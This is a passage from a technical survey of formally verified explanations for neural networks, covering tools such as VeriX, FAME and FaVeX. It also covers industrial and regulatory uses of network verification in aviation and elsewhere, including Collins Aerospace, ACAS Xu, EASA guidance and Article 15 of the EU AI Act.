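nuSHAP avoids this computation by checking sufficiency only on a sample of inputs and estimating the scores from randomly chosen orders of the features. Its results are therefore rigorous only for the sample. Suppose the sample for the two-input model lacks the input (0, 1). Every remaining input with x2 = 1 has the output 1, so x2 appears to guarantee the output on its own. Both features then get a score of 1/2, so the irrelevant one again looks as important as the relevant one.

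## Can guaranteed explanations be computed for large networks, and do they help people?

The deletion algorithm calls a verifier once for each feature, so a patient record with four facts takes four calls and a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) stopped each call after 300 seconds, so a single digit could take up to 65 hours. Each pixel the algorithm frees also widens the region that later calls must cover, which makes more neurons unstable.

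De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) say in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that minimal explanations are feasible for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. For larger networks, tools can often prove that a set of pixels suffices for the decision, but not that every pixel in the set is necessary. Researchers have found several ways to reduce the computation, but each provides only part of the original guarantee or works only under certain conditions.

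### Allowing only small changes

VeriX lets each freed pixel change by at most ε instead of over its full range. It starts by freeing the pixels that least affect the network's confidence, which it measures by blanking or inverting one pixel at a time. With ε at 5% of the brightness range, its explanations for digits contained 181 of the 784 pixels on average and took 175 seconds each. Freeing pixels in random order took 157 seconds but gave explanations of 294 pixels. For traffic signs, with ε at only 0.5%, the explanations contained 357 pixels and took 854 seconds.

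A verifier that only computes bounds saves time on images of digits, but it makes the explanations larger because every pixel it leaves undecided stays fixed. These explanations took 106 seconds to compute and contained 331 pixels.

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors and with LIME, which fits a simple model to sampled variations of the input. Anchors and LIME took between 8 and 26 seconds and returned explanations of 433 to 558 pixels. When they overlaid each Anchors explanation on 1,000 other images, only 37 of 100 explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for signs preserved the decision every time. VeriX's proofs, with which they contrast this result, don't cover a new background either, because it is a far larger change than 5%.

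Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) provide a fairer test in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, because their definition of a sufficient explanation also limits the distance. They found that 25% of Anchors' explanations were sufficient for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for CIFAR-10. Sampling therefore often gives wrong explanations even if only nearby inputs count.

### Fewer calls and smaller networks

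VeriX+, a successor to VeriX, tries to free a whole group of pixels with one call and splits the group in half if the proof fails. If only the last of 1,024 pixels matters, 20 calls can replace 1,024. But if many pixels matter, most group calls fail and waste time. FaVeX, the tool by De Palma and colleagues, therefore gives group calls a tenth of the usual time limit and, after finding the first single pixel it cannot free, tests the remaining pixels one at a time. It also reuses the case splits from earlier calls.

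Bassan and colleagues make each call cheaper by shrinking the network. They merge neurons that behave alike and compute a range that is certain to contain the original network's output. In a simplified version of their example, two hidden neurons lie between 1 and 5 and a third between 5 and 7. The network adds up their values with positive weights:

- From the separate ranges, the score of class 1 is between 8 and 22 and that of class 2 between 37 and 55, which proves that class 2 wins.
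- After merging all three neurons into one with a range from 1 to 7, the scores are between 4 and 28 and between 17 and 59. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails.
- Merging only the first two neurons restores the original ranges, and the proof succeeds on a smaller network.

The algorithm starts with a heavily merged network and splits neurons again when a proof fails. If a counterexample also changes the original network's decision, the pixel has to stay in the explanation. Given enough time, the algorithm reaches the same result as the ordinary deletion algorithm, but sooner.

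| Data | Pixels left at the time limit, standard | Pixels left, with merging | Time to finish, standard | Time to finish, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (limit 100 s) | 409 | 204 | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 (limit 1,000 s) | 449 | 308 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs (limit 10,000 s) | 502 | 231 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

Explanation size depends on how many neurons are merged. When merging left a fixed 10% of the neurons, explanations for digits still had 507 pixels at the time limit because the network was too imprecise. They had 373 pixels with 90% of the neurons left, because the calls were too slow, and 286 with 50% left.

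### Freeing many pixels at once

Testing all pixels separately and freeing every one that passes would be fast but unsound, because two features can each be unnecessary on their own even though the decision requires at least one of them, as with the home and the guarantor in the loan example.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, solve this with linear relaxation. For each rival class, the bounds give a budget, which is how much of its lead the chosen class can afford to lose, and the most that each pixel could cost. Any group of pixels whose total cost stays within every budget can be freed together. Suppose the budgets for two rival classes are 10 and 20:

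| Pixel | Cost against the first budget | Cost against the second budget | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME starts with the pixel that uses the smallest share, so it frees C and then A. Adding B would raise the first total to 12, so B stays fixed for now. Bounds computed with every pixel free are usually too loose to free any pixels, so FAME first assumes that only a limited number of pixels change, frees a group, and computes new bounds for the rest. At the end it tests the remaining pixels individually.

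The result suffices for the decision, but it may contain superfluous pixels that these bounds cannot rule out. To measure how many there could be, FAME uses attacks to find pixels that the explanation must contain. Any others might be superfluous, and VeriX+ can check them with an exact solver. The table gives average explanation sizes in pixels and running times on a laptop-class processor, with ε at 5% for digits and 1% for signs.

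| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME with bounds only | Possibly superfluous | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 44 | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 104 | 114 in 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 12 | 333 in 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 220 | 322 in 138 s |

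VeriX+ removed fewer than nine pixels on average from FAME's explanations, so the measured gap seems much too pessimistic. Boumazouza and colleagues describe FAME's explanations as consistently smaller than those of VeriX+, but FAME's are larger for the fully connected sign network. The networks are also small, and the fully connected ones have only 20 ReLUs each.

### What larger networks yield

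Boumazouza and colleagues also tested FAME on a CIFAR-10 residual network from the verification contest, with ε set to 2/255. VeriX+ timed out or ran out of memory on this network. One round of FAME freed between five and six of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. The explanation still contained 548 pixels, more than half the image.

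For the full procedure, including the individual tests at the end, they report only 241 freed pixels, which would leave an explanation of 783 pixels. These tests can only free more pixels, so the two averages may come from different sets of images. Either way, the result shows that the method runs on such a network, but it provides little evidence that the explanations are informative.

De Palma and colleagues tested the standard method on convolutional networks with about 230,000 ReLUs. With 60 seconds per call, it ran for hours on each image without finding a counterexample. It therefore could not show that any pixel was necessary, and in their example the explanation covered a large part of the digit image.

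FaVeX can instead sort the pixels into three groups: those it has freed with a proof, those for which it found a counterexample, and those it could not decide. It lets the undecided pixels vary in all later calls, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In the example, only a few pixels have counterexamples, and they suggest how one digit could turn into another.

However, a counterexample no longer proves that a pixel is necessary, because the undecided pixels changed too. In a small example with nine features, the standard method proved that the eighth could be free, but the new method put it among those with counterexamples. The undecided pixels and those with counterexamples together still provably suffice for the decision, but their ranking is only a guide.

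### Prototypes instead of pixels

A list of 548 pixels is hard to read, even with a proof. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses networks that compare patches of an image with prototypes, which are typical parts of training images. ProtoPNet, the original design, explains a prediction by presenting a fixed number of the highest-scoring prototypes, without proving that they are enough to guarantee it.

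In their example, a network distinguishes two kinds of penguin by the scores s1 to s5 of five prototypes:

emperor = 10·s1 + 10·s2 + 7·s3
royal = 5·s3 + 10·s4 + 15·s5

An image with the prototype scores 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2 gets 47 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal". If ProtoPNet reports only the top prototype, the explanation is the royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8. A second image, with the scores 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, has the same explanation but gets 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal".

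Adding the next prototype, s2 = 3, guarantees the decision, because all remaining scores are then at most 3 and "royal" leads by at least 14. The added prototype, a yellow neck patch typical of emperor penguins, counts against the decision. It is in the explanation only because it limits the other scores.

Soria and colleagues trained networks with ten prototypes per class on seven data sets. They then added prototypes in order of score until the decision was certain, which took an average of 9 prototypes for digits, 25 for cars, 41 for CIFAR-10 and 239 for birds. Ten prototypes are therefore usually too few, except for digits. A method that also uses the distances between prototypes needed only about 9 pairs of prototypes and image patches for CIFAR-10, but more than 10,000 for birds. These methods need no solver, although one variant exceeded a two-day limit on some data sets.

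Soria and colleagues conclude that explanations of this size are arguably not interpretable for humans, which weakens the claim that prototype networks are interpretable by design. The method works only on prototype networks. Its proof starts from the prototype scores, so it doesn't explain why the network detects a royal beak in a particular patch. The researchers chose the name "royal beak" themselves, since training produces only lists of numbers.

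### A guarantee for most completions

Explanations can also become smaller if they have to guarantee the decision only for most completions, that is, most ways of filling in the free features. The condition for a set X is then

probability that d(x) = d(v), given that x_i = v_i for every i in X, is at least δ

where the user chooses δ, for example 0.95. Wu and colleagues mention such probabilistic explanations as a way to reduce size but call their guarantees compromised.

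The small network shows that this compromise can affect more than a few rare exceptions. It accepts 87.1% of inputs if they are spread evenly, so with δ = 0.85 the empty set explains every acceptance. With δ = 0.875, x1 alone explains the acceptance of (0.3, 0.5), although x1 is the feature that the full guarantee shows to be unnecessary. This is because, if x1 stays at 0.3, the network accepts whenever x2 is above 0.125.

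A single deletion pass may also miss a smaller explanation, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. At (0.05, 0.5), for example, fixing x1 lowers the share of accepted completions from 87.1% to 80%. With δ = 0.85, an algorithm that tries to free x2 first has to keep it fixed, because 80% is below the threshold. It then frees x1 and returns {x2}, although the empty set also passes.

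The probability also depends on how likely each completion is. Independent random pixels are easy to sample, but they look like noise, so a high probability computed from them is weak evidence about photographs.

### Which changes should count?

The same question arises for explanations with a full guarantee. For the small network at (0.3, 0.5), the answer depends on how far each free input may move:

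| Permitted change | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.275 | The empty set |
| At least 0.275 but less than 0.375 | {x1} and {x2} |
| 0.375 or more | {x2} |

Fixing x1 guarantees acceptance within a distance of 0.3 but not over the full range. A user who sees the explanation {x1} without the distance would wrongly conclude that the guarantee holds over the full range.

Wu and colleagues found a similar effect for a handwritten zero. As they reduced ε from 100% to 10% and then to 5%, the explanation shrank, and at 1% it was empty. An empty explanation is correct, but it shows only that the network is locally robust. VeriX's explanations for traffic signs have a related weakness. The 357 pixels guarantee the decision only if each remaining pixel changes by no more than 0.5%, which is little more than one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

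Allowing every value avoids this problem and suits tables with a few meaningful columns. Gomes and colleagues take this approach and report that their bounds, which also simplify the solver's constraints, reduced explanation time by up to 89%. But for images, full ranges include mostly noise. Fixing 181 pixels of a digit leaves 603 free, and even if each could only be black or white, there would be 2⁶⁰³ completions, hardly any of which would look like handwriting. An explanation may have to include a pixel just because the decision changes on some meaningless pattern.

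Counting only realistic inputs would be better. For text, Wu and colleagues describe earlier work that replaces each word only with one of its closest neighbours in the network's numerical representation. For tables, people can write down known constraints. In the loan example, suppose that every home owner has a steady income. Owning a home then guarantees approval, so {b} is an explanation on its own, whereas without the constraint the explanation was {a, b}.

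The shorter explanation is correct for all real applicants, but it leaves out the rule's income check. This may mislead someone who wants to know how the rule works, because the explanation depends on who applies as well as on the rule. It also stops being valid if home owners without a steady income start to apply.

For photographs, one could put a generative model in front of the classifier, as is done when verifying realistic image changes, and explain the decision in terms of the generator's inputs. These inputs would need a meaning that people understand.

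### Faithful to the model, useful to a person

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does, and useful if it helps someone predict the model's decisions, notice an error or challenge a result. A proof can establish faithfulness within the chosen range of changes, but usefulness has to be tested with people.

Most of the experiments described here measure size and running time instead. Boumazouza and colleagues consider a smaller explanation strictly better as long as it is still sufficient, and Bassan and colleagues call the preference for small explanations a common assumption. Size is easy to measure, but 181 scattered pixels may be harder to understand than one connected area of 400 pixels.

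Wu and colleagues' examples suggest that readers could misunderstand VeriX's explanations. The explanation for a handwritten "2" includes parts of the black background, because white pixels there could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3". The explanation is faithful, but a reader who expects the outline of the digit may take these pixels for errors. Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. The explanations marked the painted lines and some of the empty ground between them, which the researchers attribute to the network checking where the centreline is absent. This interpretation is plausible, but it comes from VeriX's developers and doesn't show whether a pilot or safety engineer would reach the same conclusion.

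Soria and colleagues cite two user studies. Colin and others (2022) question the practical usefulness of methods that highlight important parts of an image, while Davoodi and others (2023) support the claim that people can interpret prototypes. Neither result applies directly to explanations with guarantees. People may understand a single prototype but still be unable to use a list of 239.

An explanation can be useful even if nobody reads all of it. In experiments by Soria and colleagues, explanations were larger when the network was wrong. For cars, guaranteed explanations contained an average of 12 prototypes for correct decisions and 141 for incorrect ones. An unusually large explanation could therefore serve as a warning, although these averages don't show how many errors it would catch or how many false alarms it would cause.

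An auditor could also use the guarantee to check a specific suspicion. Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses skin conditions and is supposed to rely on the visible lesions. If the lesions provably suffice for a patient's diagnosis, changing the recorded skin tone cannot alter the diagnosis. If they do not suffice, the verifier may return a counterexample in which only the skin tone differs. This check works best when skin tone is a separate input. In a photograph, skin tone affects many pixels, and the auditor would first have to define which pixel changes represent a different skin tone.

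## Where has industry used these methods, and what do standards ask for?

The industrial projects with the most published detail concern verification rather than repair or explanation, and most come from aviation. Fujitsu's repair of its car classifier, described above, used a search without a proof. Aircraft makers have to show a regulator that their software does nothing unintended. They usually judge how thorough their tests are by structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, but this measure fails for neural networks. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, every input involves all neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

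### Bearing life at Collins Aerospace

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could help with the approval of machine learning. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises their April 2023 report. Their test case was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground.

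Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe how Collins verified such a network. It is a convolutional network that reads a time window of condition indicators, which are numbers that reflect the state of the bearing. The output is also a number, so robustness needs a tolerance δ:

for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ

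Kirov and colleagues call this property stability. They also checked monotonicity, for example that the estimate does not rise when an indicator shifts towards more wear. For the version that Collins contributed to the annual contest, Ladner and colleagues list three networks with different numbers of filters and input sizes, and shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point. The estimate at that point is a known number, so a verifier can analyse a single copy of the network, whereas checking monotonicity over all pairs of inputs would require two copies.

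A network that always predicts 500 hours would satisfy both properties, but the benchmark's if-then rules can exclude it, for instance by requiring different estimates for new and worn bearings.

The verification combined abstract interpretation with simulations that search for violations. Collins wanted to know whether the requirements hold for all inputs, but the team checked them only around the points in the test data set. For example, if the test points have readings of 10, 30 and 50 and the verifier proves stability within 5 of each, no proof covers readings between 15 and 25. Kirov and colleagues leave to future work a closer investigation of this step, including mathematical limits on the error it causes.

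Engineers can fill such gaps if they know how fast the output can change. Suppose they compare the small network from the opening section with a reference function at grid points 0.1 apart, which takes 231 tests, and find errors of at most 0.02. Every input is within 0.05 of a grid point in each coordinate, and over that distance the network's output changes by at most 0.1. If the reference also changes by at most 0.1, the error cannot exceed 0.02 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.22 anywhere. But with five inputs and 21 grid values for each, the method takes about four million tests, and a time window with a hundred readings would need far too many to run. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière presents a Collins method that also aims to limit the error on unseen inputs with mathematical certainty instead of a statistical confidence level.

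ForMuLA, a study with the regulator as a partner, demonstrated the methods on an industrial network, but it was not a regulatory approval. The summary recommends no particular tool and names scalability as the main obstacle.

Even a fully verified estimator of an aircraft engine's remaining useful life would have a limited role for now. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) explains that operators can get "maintenance credit" for health monitoring on the ground, but only for tasks that do not affect safety, and that the rules for assuring the software are still being written. Its model is a tree of readable rules that a solver could analyse exactly, but the developers have not yet run one, so their monotonicity claim, for example, is not a machine-checked proof.

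### A safety net for collision avoidance

The ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked for the ACAS Xu networks describe only part of what the system should do. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, consider them insufficient for certification. They use the original table of advice as the specification instead. The authorities have already recognised the table, so engineers only have to show that the new system gives the same advice.

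The table contains advice only for certain distances, angles and speeds. Neighbouring values of these quantities form the corners of a box. For every box, the network has to satisfy this condition:

every advisory the network can give in the box is the table's advisory at one of its corners

For example, if the table has "weak left" at some corners of a box and "strong left" at the others, the network may output either of these inside the box but never "strong right".

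The team built the system in four steps:

1. Train the networks on the entire table. Overfitting, normally a fault, is welcome here because the aim is to copy the table.
2. Check each box with DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier based on linear bounds.
3. Pass the undecided boxes to the complete verifiers Reluplex and Planet.
4. Store the boxes that fail, together with the part of the table that covers them.

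In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation lies in one of the stored boxes. If it does, the system uses the stored part of the table, which is the safety net. Otherwise it uses the network. This is a kind of provable repair, since it corrects the system's behaviour exactly where the network fails, without changing the weights.

For each network design, DeepPoly took about 15 minutes and the complete verifiers took another 48 to 63 hours. The list of failed boxes is 974 kilobytes for the networks that Katz and colleagues had verified, but about 4 kilobytes for the two new designs, or about 170 boxes at 24 bytes each. One of the new designs has the same layer sizes as the old networks, so the improvement must come mainly from the training data and method, not from a larger network.

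The proof covers only a small part of the table. Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only encounters without vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. With all speeds there are about 36.8 billion. At the same rate, checking them all would have taken roughly 700 years on the same computer, although one could divide the work among many machines. The team justifies the restriction with an unproven engineering judgement that these speeds are the worst case most of the time. Copying the table also copies its faults, such as those Jeannin and colleagues found in the table for airliners.

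To connect the proof to certification, the team wrote an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence and reasoning. Some of its 120 elements are "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. One defeater is that agreement with the standard table may not be enough, and the team answers it with simulations that compare the new system's behaviour with the original's. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* later presented patterns for such arguments and applied them to ACAS Xu.

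Airbus continued this work by using the verifier PyRAT on versions of the networks that store numbers as 8-bit integers, which suit the small computers on board. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes the verification. These versions do most of the calculation in whole numbers, so there are fewer rounding errors, and PyRAT's bounds include the rounding errors from the remaining floating-point operations. Airbus used the results to build a hybrid system and to propose a route to certification. Neither this system nor the one by Damour and colleagues was a deployed product.

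### A backup that decides in flight

Collins also analysed a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. Cofer (2023) reports in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the verifier Marabou confirmed, as expected, that the network always turns its aircraft away if both aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But Marabou showed that the network does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Nobody had intended this behaviour. Boeing had trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

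In a related demonstration, Collins ran a monitoring program alongside the network. The program predicts the paths of both aircraft and switches to a conventional backup planner if the network's plan looks unsafe. The team also ran the monitor with a deliberately defective network.

The hybrid ACAS Xu system needs a proof about the network, because it relies on the network wherever the proof succeeded. Collins's monitor depends instead on correct predictions of where both aircraft will go. Because it needs no proof about the network, it also works with networks that are too large to verify, provided that the backup can always take over in time.

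### Moorings, photographs and welds

CEA-List, the French institute behind PyRAT, has also applied it outside aviation. The institute worked with the energy company Technip Energies on a network that detects when a mooring line holding a floating offshore platform in place has failed. The network has seven inputs, five outputs and three hidden layers of 25 neurons each. Lemesle and colleagues tested four safety properties that cover large ranges of the inputs, so between 60% and 100% of the neurons were unstable.

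| Method in PyRAT | Properties proved | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes without splitting | 0 of 4 | 0.1 s |
| Zonotopes, splitting the input ranges | 4 of 4 | 95 s |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting ReLUs | 4 of 4 | 95 s |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 4 of 4 | 6 s |

Constrained zonotopes use inequalities to constrain the shared noise terms. Hybrid zonotopes also describe each ReLU exactly using binary variables, as in mixed-integer programming. The solver Gurobi then handles the resulting problem. Hybrid zonotopes were the fastest method here because the network is tiny. On the 186 ACAS Xu problems, however, they left 150 undecided, while constrained zonotopes with input splitting left one.

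These are complete proofs, with published times, about a network built for an industrial task, but they do not show that the network detects every broken line. To prove that, someone would have to describe all the ways a line can fail and what the sensors would then record.

PyRAT has also been useful for images in the French research programme Confiance.ai. The industrial partners considered images of 224 by 224 pixels small, although each has 150,528 colour values. Networks trained with guaranteed bounds were 95% accurate, and PyRAT proved them locally robust on more than 90% of the test images. This is far higher than the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 reported above, but it does not show that the training method was better. Lemesle and colleagues say only that the permitted changes were small, and the task may also have been easier.

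CAISAR, CEA-List's open-source verification platform, has been deployed in a weld-inspection case at the carmaker Renault, according to the institute's page *AI robustness and safety characterization software*. The page gives no specification, success rate or running time, so it is evidence of industrial interest but not of what the method achieved.

### A pipeline for manufacturers

Khedher, Awadid and colleagues (2024), in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, recommend a procedure for companies that want to assess a network:

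1. Try to prove robustness with a verifier.
2. If the network is too complex or has too many inputs, attack it instead.
3. If an attack succeeds, improve the network, for example by adding noisy copies of the training data.

The researchers, who include developers of PyRAT, also give a reason for changing this order. Verification takes a lot of computation, and a network that already fails simple attacks needs improvement before anyone tries to prove it robust. Running the attacks first seems the better advice, and it saves time in counterexample-guided repair for the same reason.

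Gradient masking, one of the listed defences, can defeat the purpose of the pipeline. It hides from an attacker how the output responds to small input changes, so attacks may fail although adversarial examples still exist. After such a change, the company should go back to the first step wherever possible instead of repeating only the second.

Khedher and colleagues propose the pipeline but leave its use in real industrial cases to future work. They also found that methods for time series are not advanced enough. This matters in industry because many networks there process sensor data over time, as the Collins estimator does.

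### Why the file format needs an exact meaning

In each of these projects, one program trains the network, another verifies it and a third runs it on the final device. The network's file is often in the ONNX format, and a proof holds on the device only if all three programs interpret that file in the same way.

Suppose a format requires a result to be rounded to a whole number but doesn't define the rounding rule. One program may round 2.5 to 2 and another may round it to 3, and neither has a bug, because both follow the format. If the system accepts at 3 or more, a verifier that rounds up can correctly prove that its version always accepts, while the device, which rounds down, rejects.

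SONNX (Safe ONNX), a working group in the ONNX community, is developing a version of the ONNX format for safety-critical systems. Its members include Airbus, Thales, CEA and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. *Dependable AI*, an article by Critical Software, a Portuguese member company, describes two of the group's papers from 2026.

The first paper concerns single operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. Each operation has a high-level specification of its mathematical meaning and a low-level specification of its implementation. The developers prove that the two agree and then generate code from the low-level one, for example in C. The paper also shows how to verify properties of networks, such as robustness.

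The second paper concerns the order in which a program performs its operations. In the small network, the program can compute h1 and h2 in either order, but it needs both before computing y. The high-level description allows any valid order. The low-level description fixes one, and the developers prove that it always produces the same, correct result.

Together, these papers provide a verified reference program. Manufacturers will usually run faster, optimised code, which they can test against the reference. But to extend the guarantee to the device, they would have to prove that the optimised code agrees with the reference, or run the reference itself.

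### Which rules are binding

Standards and laws differ in their legal force, and only some of them deal with formal methods specifically.

| Document | Legal force | Status | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary | Published in 2023 | The subject of the standard |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Voluntary | Published in 2023 | No method prescribed |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, which EASA can apply to individual projects | Published in March 2024 | One possible kind of evidence |
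| ED-324/ARP6983 | None until authorities recognise it | In development in 2026 | One possible kind of evidence |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No method prescribed |

ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust. A company can follow it to make its verification easier to review, but the standard does not require anyone to verify a network. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2022 draft, which defines a domain as the set of possible inputs, characterised by attributes of the environment. This is the same idea as the condition P in a specification, so defining the domain for images is as difficult as finding a formula that defines a pedestrian.

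ISO/IEC 25059 extends the general quality model for software to AI. A quality model lists the characteristics by which people can judge a product. In the 2022 draft that Wang and colleagues describe, robustness is a new part of reliability, next to maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. The draft defines robustness as the degree to which a system keeps its level of performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can prove this for literally any circumstances, so the user still has to choose which property to prove and for which inputs.

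The terms also vary between documents, which can mislead readers. Other ISO/IEC documents treat reliability as part of robustness, rather than robustness as part of reliability. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), the agency's concept paper uses "stability" for a network's response to changes in regular inputs and "robustness" for its response to adverse ones, while the ISO/IEC standards tend to call both robustness. Cofer uses "stability" for small changes around training points, including adversarial changes, and "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the permitted range. Engineers who submit a proof of local robustness should therefore state the formula, because an assessor may call the same result either stability or robustness.

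### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA's main concept for approving machine learning is learning assurance. It covers all the planned activities that show, with adequate confidence, that a developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the result performs, generalises and withstands disturbances as required. Learning assurance extends the usual V-shaped development process, which runs from requirements down to code and back up to tests. It adds a second V for data, training and checking the trained model, which makes the process a W.

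Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose authors work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, explain what the concept paper expects. Developers have to:

- document the data and show that they suit the intended conditions of use
- test performance on independent data
- give quantifiable limits on how much worse the model may perform on unseen inputs
- show that the model is stable and robust
- show that converting the trained model for the aircraft's computer does not degrade it

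Formal methods can help mainly with the last two items. The concept paper does not require formal methods, and EASA is still exploring them as an acceptable means of compliance. EASA can apply the guidance to individual projects through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025.

Aviation software has a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect. EASA initially accepts no machine-learning components at levels A and B, and at the other levels it accepts only components trained before use on labelled examples. A proof does not currently exempt a developer from these limits.

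MLEAP, a two-year project for EASA, examined which methods could meet these expectations. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis carried it out. The project found formal methods suitable for checking stability and whether a system can reach certain states, but not very suitable for measuring bias or variance. Most proofs are local, except for networks with few inputs, and most tools are still academic. The project's bounds on generalisation error were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. It recommends combining formal, statistical and practical tests, though its conclusions do not bind EASA.

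### A joint standard and an American test case

Aviation authorities usually rely on standards that industry and regulators write together. For conventional aircraft software, the standard is DO-178C, which Europe calls ED-12C. The standard for machine learning will be ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE planned to release it in mid-2026. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a 2026 conference abstract by Kirov, still described it as under development.

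The first release is to cover only levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA worries that the standard may come too late for the aviation rules the agency has to write under the AI Act. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished network.

The FAA wants applicants to measure the network itself. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics, including its precision, its expected error and its sensitivity, which is how strongly its output reacts to a changed input. A verifier can calculate a guaranteed limit on sensitivity but not on the expected error, which also depends on the operational profile.

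The FAA learns from individual applications before writing general rules. One is Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function, which uses a compact neural network to suggest good altitudes to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

Collins described the network, its intended conditions of use, the training data and the training procedure, and submitted test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules, and the FAA approved the agreement in an issue paper, a document it uses for unusual certification questions. This case came closest to an approved product of those described here. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention a formal proof among the evidence.

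The FAA has also begun to study much more critical uses. In July 2026 it published a technical research report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, on a machine-learning system at level A. The report does not approve the system.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act, the general European law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training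 data.

The article sets no numerical threshold and prescribes no method of proof. A company can therefore use a certificate of local robustness as evidence, but it must still argue that the permitted changes are large enough and that the verified inputs represent the system's actual use. A safety net like the one for ACAS Xu fits the article's reference to backup plans particularly well.

The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for AI in certain regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems used in areas such as employment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

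Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, cars and trains, which have their own safety laws, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those laws. For aviation, EASA is preparing the changes in rulemaking project RMT.0742.

### Is a proof enough for a regulator?

None of the rules and approvals described here treats a proof about a neural network as sufficient evidence. Since 2011, DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, has allowed developers of conventional aircraft software to replace some tests with proofs. But they still have to test the program on the aircraft's computer, because a proof about the source code does not rule out every fault in the combination of software and hardware.

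For neural networks, Cofer suggests that the evidence should depend on the risk and complexity of the task. At level D, he would treat the network as a black box and test whether it meets its requirements, with some information about its data and design. For more critical uses, up to level A, he would accept only networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs. Their developers would have to complete the full learning assurance process and show that the network does nothing unintended. They could show this with formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data.

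This is an industry proposal, and it goes beyond EASA's present limits. It also shows that proofs would be most valuable for small networks that have few inputs but whose errors could have serious consequences, such as those for collision avoidance. Dense testing of such networks quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, while verifiers can already cover large parts of the input space. By contrast, a level D function can be approved with tests alone, and camera-based systems are too complex for the proofs that a level A function would need.
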